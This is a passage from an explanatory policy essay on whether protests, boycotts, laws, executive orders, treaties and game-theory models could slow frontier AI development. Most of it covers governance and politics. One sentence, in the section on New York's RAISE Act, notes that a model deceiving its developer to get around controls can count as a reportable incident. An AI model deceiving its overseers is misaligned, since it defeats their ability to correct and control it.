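These are the largest measurable results that any opponents of AI have achieved, but they are small compared with the industry's plans. The 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity. That is about 4% of the 106 gigawatts that analysts expect American data centres to need by 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Bousquin reported in *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums* (2026)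 that construction spending was still accelerating in October 2026.

A town's refusal also doesn't always stop construction. In Saline, Michigan, a short drive from Ypsilanti, residents voted against a $16 billion data centre and construction began weeks later, according to Fortune (2026). Even when a refusal holds, the developer can try the next county, another state or another country. Each move delays the project, but residents who only want quiet and cheap electricity have no reason to oppose it elsewhere.

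The delay also takes effect late, because a large data centre can take a year or more to build. One that a council refuses today might not have been used to train a model until 2028. If superintelligence is one year away, developers will build it in data centres that already exist or are nearly finished. If it is four years away, a long series of refusals could make computing power noticeably scarcer.

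### Customers who leave

Customers are easy to recruit because leaving a chatbot takes a minute. The clearest measured example came after OpenAI agreed to supply the US military in late February 2026. The data company Sensor Tower found that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from one day to the next. Anthropic had refused the military's terms, and its Claude app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Within days, OpenAI added wording to its agreement against domestic surveillance of Americans.

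The boycott may have contributed to that change, but OpenAI's own staff were protesting at the same time, and the company kept the military contract. One day's removals don't show how many people stayed away, and ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users.

A boycott can do lasting damage when the alternatives are just as good. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) reports that Bud Light's American sales were about 28% lower in the three months after a conservative boycott began. Drinkers bought other beers instead. People who leave ChatGPT can switch just as easily, but if they choose Claude or Gemini, their money goes to another company in the same race. Switching could reward a company for keeping a promise, such as a conditional pause. It wouldn't slow frontier AI development unless customers left all the companies together, and businesses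 that have rebuilt their work around AI would find that much harder than changing beer.

### Whether small groups need the public

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes in which workers, residents, campaigners and others made demands of organisations that build or use AI. The results depended partly on coalitions, publicity, how much the organisation stood to lose by giving in, and whether it had an alternative. Victories were often partial or reversible, as Google's staff found. The researchers chose well-documented cases, so the study can't show how often such groups win.

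Public anger can change a policy quickly when an alternative exists, as it did in Britain in August 2020. An algorithm had set the grades of school-leavers whose exams were cancelled because of Covid-19. Students protested, parents and MPs joined in, and four days after the results came out the government agreed to use teachers' grades instead.

The geneticists didn't need public support to stop their own experiments. Google's staff didn't need a mass movement either, since they only had to persuade their managers. The Hollywood writers went on strike themselves, but it probably helped that 72% of Americans sided with them over the studios in a Gallup poll. Opponents of data centres depend on the public most, because councillors want to know that voters will support them if they refuse a project.

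"Pacing the Frontier" asks for international tools that only governments can establish, so the staff who signed it resemble the residents more than the geneticists. Politicians have more reason to provide those tools if voters care.

Staff can help create that public support because they know things about AI companies that outsiders don't. PauseAI had campaigned for more than three years before researchers' warnings brought its surge of sign-ups in September 2026. A few credible insiders could therefore help a much larger movement mobilise faster, even if they never went on strike.

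## How fast can governments act, and what if rivals do not?

Even if a few insiders mobilized a huge movement overnight, its members would still have to wait for lawmakers to act. Existing laws on frontier AI show how long governments take to decide and then to implement their decisions. No mass movement preceded any of these laws, so the timelines below start from the first published draft.

### Laws already passed

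The European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft barely covered general models, because ChatGPT was still 19 months away. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the EU then "scrambled to modify" the act. Member governments gave final approval in May 2024. Duties for developers of general models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine those developers a year later, more than five years after its first draft.

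Developers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can make a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but it can't stop the company from training one outside Europe.

Rules can be delayed even after a law has passed. The EU AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. For AI built into products such as machinery, it proposed August 2028.

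California was much faster on its second attempt. State senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill in February 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required much less, and Newsom signed it within nine months of its introduction. Developers of the largest models must now publish their plans for avoiding catastrophes, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

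The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it to follow California's law and drop that ban. From January 2027, companies will have 72 hours to report an incident. Under both state laws, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count as an incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

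| Law | First draft | Binding decision | First duties for frontier developers | Time to decide | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 37 months | 14 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 9 months | 3 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 9 months | 12 months |

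None of these laws stops a company from training a more capable model. The two states acted quickly partly because their laws required so little. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state legislators turned from liability towards transparency after the fight over Wiener's first bill. California's decision took almost 20 months if counted from that first bill.

A law can also be in force and do very little. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy group, cites a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks that still lacked a settled definition of a key term four years later. It says a proposed rule to have experts assess each frontier model before release would likewise bind only as far as the responsible agency had the staff and tools to keep up. Because there are roughly five frontier labs, the institute thinks government assessors might be faster than a new industry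 of private ones.

### The proposals in Congress

Congress made little progress on AI legislation in 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate had several more, including a kill-switch bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, but *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of them. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of progress to a lack of consensus and Trump's opposition to regulation.

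*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models tested, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Published | What the government could stop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026, since revised | Models it judges dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
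| SAFE AI Act | Outline in November 2026, then a discussion draft | Models that fail its standards; capabilities growing faster than a set rate; fully automated AI research | Most measures start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | 3 December 2026 | The release of any advanced model it hasn't approved | No Republican sponsor |

The FRONTIER Act shows that members of Congress can draft a bill quickly. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July, seven weeks after the discussion draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* says the bill would let the government suspend even models that a company used only internally.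 That power matters if the main danger is AI that speeds up research before anyone outside the company has seen it.

The July version would also have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations published a letter asking the Senate to set binding safety standards and let states keep their powers (ARI, 2026). None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. The letter may have helped, but nobody has shown that it did, and Obernolte's name isn't on the revised bill.

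The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". The bill is the first to directly address the pace of AI development. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Its only Republican backer is Celeste Maloy of Utah.

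If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act as quickly as California passed SB 53, the act would become law in about August 2027, and most of it would take effect in February 2029, a little over two years from now. That is soon enough if superintelligence is three or four years away, but not if it is one or two. The power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately, long before the government had inspectors who could identify dangerous models.

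Nine months is an optimistic guess. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

### Action without a new law

The White House has moved much faster. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces a sharp change in officials' attitudes to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. By 2 June, Trump had signed an order that asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*).

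At the government's request, OpenAI soon released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, which Sam Altman told followers was "bad news". By 8 July the company had permission for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the episode made government approval of new models a formal practice, although Congress had never voted for it.

A second order followed on 29 September, along with the voluntary safety accord that six companies signed. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Hashim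 and colleagues report that the force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

The government therefore went from alarm to a working system of delays in about three months, without a mass movement forcing it to. But compliance with the June order is voluntary. The president has many ways to hurt a company that refuses, which may be enough for now, but could also drop the arrangement at any time. The MONITOR Act would make compliance a legal duty.

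### What made March 2020 so quick

Legislatures can pass major laws within days if they want to. On 19 March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, Senate Republicans introduced an economic rescue bill worth about $2.2 trillion. The Senate passed it by 96 votes to none on 25 March, and two days later the House approved it and Trump signed it. Payments began to reach households roughly two weeks later. In Britain, ministers introduced the Coronavirus Act on 19 March, and it became law on 25 March.

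People could watch the harm grow every day, and members of every party feared the same thing. The American law also gave people money, which few politicians wanted to block. Officials already had much of what they needed. The American tax agency held millions of bank details, and British ministers had a draft law left over from planning for a flu pandemic. The British act also had an expiry date, which made its sweeping powers easier to accept. But haste also helped fraudsters take tens of billions of dollars from the American relief programmes.

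A pause on AI would take money away from powerful people, so a vote of 96 to 0 is hard to imagine. But campaigners can prepare in the same way, by drafting a bill that has an expiry date and that an existing agency could enforce.

### The campaign funds and the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, which started with more than $100 million, is the biggest of the AI industry's super PACs. Super PACs are American campaign funds that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's main rival is Public First, a network that supports regulation and has received money from Anthropic.

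The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), an analysis for The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. Bores lost in June. He said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", but other legislators may have concluded that if they write an AI law, their opponents will get heavy funding.

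The November elections went worse for the industry. The AI funds' largest general election bet lost in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). AI and cryptocurrency companies spent $250 million on the midterms. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, calculated that their candidates lost nine of the first 12 competitive races to be called, and that the companies had spent $74.7 million on the losers and $28.3 million on the winners.

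Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million left. Just 5% of the AI funds' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, so cryptocurrency money probably made up much of the spending behind the losers. Democrats also won control of Congress that night, and many Republicans would have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements.

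Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape some important races. Politicians have learned that the industry's money can't guarantee a win, but they haven't yet seen a national election decided by the issue of frontier AI.

### Company leaders who want to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him, Axios reported. Industries rarely ask for this, and their support weakens the claim that restraint is an unrealistic idea held only by outsiders.

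What they would accept is less clear. In October, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. A month later, Amodei published a tougher plan that would let the government block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks called this "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to protect themselves.

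On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over their leaders' calls that month, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that these public statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. American antitrust law forbids rivals to agree to produce less, because customers then pay more or get a worse product. A joint decision to release weaker chatbots for a year could look like such an agreement, even if everyone involved was trying to prevent a catastrophe.

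Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to issue guidance. The law gives companies much more freedom to lobby together for a rule than to agree on one privately. So the lawsuit may push companies to ask Congress to slow them down, which is legally safer but adds time for a decision.

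### The race as a game

Trump and many others have a more basic objection to slowing down. They say China would carry on and take the lead. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can show when that is true.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each either race towards superintelligence or pause. A country that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and one whose rival wins safely gets nothing. A racing country is more likely to win, but if it does, there is a 15% chance that people lose control of its superintelligence. In that case, both countries suffer a loss of *C*. If *C* is 3, losing control is three times as bad as winning is good.

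Pausing doesn't mean giving up. A country that pauses can still win later, and safely. If two equal countries both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, so the payoff is 0.50. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning rises to about 82%. With *C* at 1, the racer's payoff is

0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 1) = 0.57.

The table gives all the payoffs for equal rivals under the model's main assumptions.

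| Your country | Its rival | Your payoff if *C* = 1 | Your payoff if *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Races | Races | 0.275 | −0.025 |

If *C* is 1, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and get 0.275 each, although each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that AI companies describe, and what people have in mind when they say nobody can stop the race.

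If *C* is 3, racing against a country that has paused now yields 0.33, less than the 0.50 from pausing too. But pausing while the rival races is still the worst outcome. Each country does best by matching the other, so either a shared pause or a shared race can last. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of Trust, because the outcome depends on what each side believes about the other.

### When a pause serves each country's own interest

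The model gives exact conditions. A country prefers to pause alongside a rival that has paused if

*C* ≥ (*W* ÷ *r*) × (1 − e^(−*r*/*σ*)) × *q* − 1,

and prefers to pause even against a rival that races if

*C* ≥ ((1 − *r*) × *W* ÷ *r*) × (e^(*r*/*σ*) − 1) × *q* − 1.

Here *r* is the 15% risk from racing, and *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both do the same thing. *W* measures how much the winner gains over the loser, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. *σ* is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. Racing is less useful when *σ* is high, because speed has less effect on who wins.

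For equal rivals with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, the two thresholds for *C* are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both countries race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they need to trust or check each other to pause. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other didn't. Many people would put human extinction far above 8.9, so on their view pausing is in each country's own interest. A leader who thinks losing control would be about as bad as a deep recession might put *C* below 1.6.

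The thresholds depend heavily on the inputs. Raising *σ* from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, and nobody knows how to measure *σ*. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, a shared pause would need a *C* of at least 2.9. The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of researchers, many of whom would choose a very different number.

An unequal race is harder to stop. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both countries made the same choice, and *C* is 3. The leader then does best to pause whatever the other country does, because its lead is safe enough. But the country behind does best to race, because the leader's pause is its only real chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion.

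The model also uses the same value of *C* for both governments, but a mass movement might change it in only one country. If the movement persuaded American leaders that losing control would be ten times as bad as winning is good, while Chinese leaders kept *C* at 1, the United States would pause and China would race. A movement that wants a lasting pause therefore has to consider opinion in both countries.

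Several other assumptions in the model favour a pause. Pausing removes all the risk, though a real pause might only reduce it. The countries choose once, so neither can promise to pause and then cheat. There are only two countries, and adding more would probably make restraint harder. Each country is a single rational player, whereas a real president must also think about winning elections and pleasing donors.

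Roussel and colleagues cite President Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023 and the safety institutes that several countries set up as evidence that leaders are taking the danger more seriously. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend was less steady than they suggest. But concern in Washington is probably higher now than it was under Biden, after the break-ins of July 2026 and the new orders from the White House. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. The group's argument still refutes the claim that self-interest always favours racing, because one plausible number that makes racing the worse choice is enough to do so.

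### A treaty that somebody could check

Countries that need to trust each other can write a treaty with inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafts one. Barnett, whose list of obstacles starts from this plan, is one of those colleagues. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its governing council, and other countries would join in response to both benefits and pressure.

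The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The limit is strict, at a hundredth of the threshold in the original FRONTIER Act. It would have prevented DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about four times the permitted computation to train. People could keep using existing models.

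To check compliance, intelligence agencies and police would first look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, while factories would account for new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would have constant physical access to the chips, so they could tell whether a data centre was training a new model or just running an existing one. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this monitoring.

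The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers, and check approved training runs for methods that came from banned research.

Inspections can reveal secret cheating but can't stop a country that cheats openly. The draft's response to open cheating is sanctions, and then whatever other means members choose to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, which could include force. Inspectors may also have trouble finding the chips if even Nvidia, the biggest seller of AI chips, can lose track of them. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a firm called Megaspeed, and he said he hadn't known.

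Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would block useful AI, hurt financial markets, end the American lead and create powers that a government could abuse. It might also have to last for decades. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these harms, though a reader who thinks the chance is one in a million will reasonably disagree. They also admit that no government wants to sign it yet.

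### How a conditional pause would work

Companies could agree to the conditional pause that Stop the AI Race wants without waiting for a treaty.

The payoff table shows why this might work, if its two players are companies instead of countries. Suppose *C* is 3. A company that simply pauses gets −0.19 if its rival keeps racing. A company that promises to pause only if its rival does can keep racing too, and gets −0.025, the same as if it had promised nothing. If the rival makes the same promise, both pause and each gets 0.50.

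If *C* is 1, a company would do best to make the same promise, wait for its rival to stop, and then secretly carry on, for a payoff of 0.57. Outsiders would therefore need to see how the companies were using their chips, perhaps through the cloud providers that rent them out. The companies would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a more capable model.

Hassabis has said he would be open to the idea, but he has not promised to do it. The antitrust lawsuit may make others more cautious, because a pledge that depends on what competitors do looks much more like an agreement among them than a request for legislation does. The pledge also works worldwide only if it depends on Chinese developers too, and then a single developer in Hangzhou could release every developer in San Francisco by refusing to join.

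### What China might do

Chinese people are more positive about AI than Americans are. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. Online surveys in China reach mostly educated people in cities, and some respondents may be careful about what they tell a pollster.

Very little evidence exists on whether the Chinese public wants to slow AI down. For *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and colleagues surveyed 566 people about the Future of Life Institute's open letter. About 27% supported a pause of six months or more, while about 91% wanted a framework of ethics and safety rules for every large model used in public services. The sample was small and not random, but the results suggest that the Chinese public, like the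 American public, prefers rules to a halt.

The Chinese government can regulate AI quickly. It published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, finished them in July and put them into effect in August. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public. The rules mainly govern chatbots' output, including on politics. They give officials practice in blocking models but don't limit how capable a model can become.

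The Chinese government plans to expand the use of AI, and in August 2025 it set a target for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% of users by 2027. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. But Chinese safety guidance published in September 2025 covers the risk of losing control of AI. President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Andrew Yao, China's most honoured computer scientist, signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

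China's leaders have reason to fear an uncontrolled AI, since they tolerate few rivals for power. They also have reason to reject a freeze that would leave America ahead. The Soviet Union rejected the American nuclear plan for a similar reason. Nobody outside China's leadership knows which concern would matter more, and an American president could find out by making a serious offer, which a protest movement can't do itself.

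### Slowing down alone

If China refused, the United States could still slow down by itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

Suppose the United States paused for a year, and a Chinese company needed six months to catch up. The most advanced AI in the world would not improve during those six months. If the company then advanced at two-thirds of the American speed because it had fewer chips, it would make four months' worth of American progress in the remaining six. The pause would have delayed superintelligence by eight months and left America four months behind.

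An eight-month delay would be valuable if superintelligence were two years away. Researchers could work on controlling AI, inspectors could learn their jobs, and negotiators could offer China a deal that the United States had already shown it meant to keep. The delay might be longer than in the example, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to study. Tighter export controls on chips could extend it further.

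Roussel and colleagues quote James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, who believes a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". A Chinese spy who stole an American lab's best methods could also cut six months to one month, and companies might move their work abroad. The time is wasted if nobody uses it, and a government that paused under public pressure might have no plan for what came next.

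In the model, the temptation to race is strongest when rivals are level, because a small burst of speed can then decide who wins. A long American pause would end with the rivals level, probably with less trust than before. In the example, a three-month pause would delay the frontier by the full three months and still leave half of the lead. An American government acting alone would therefore do better with a short pause it had prepared for than with a long, unprepared one.
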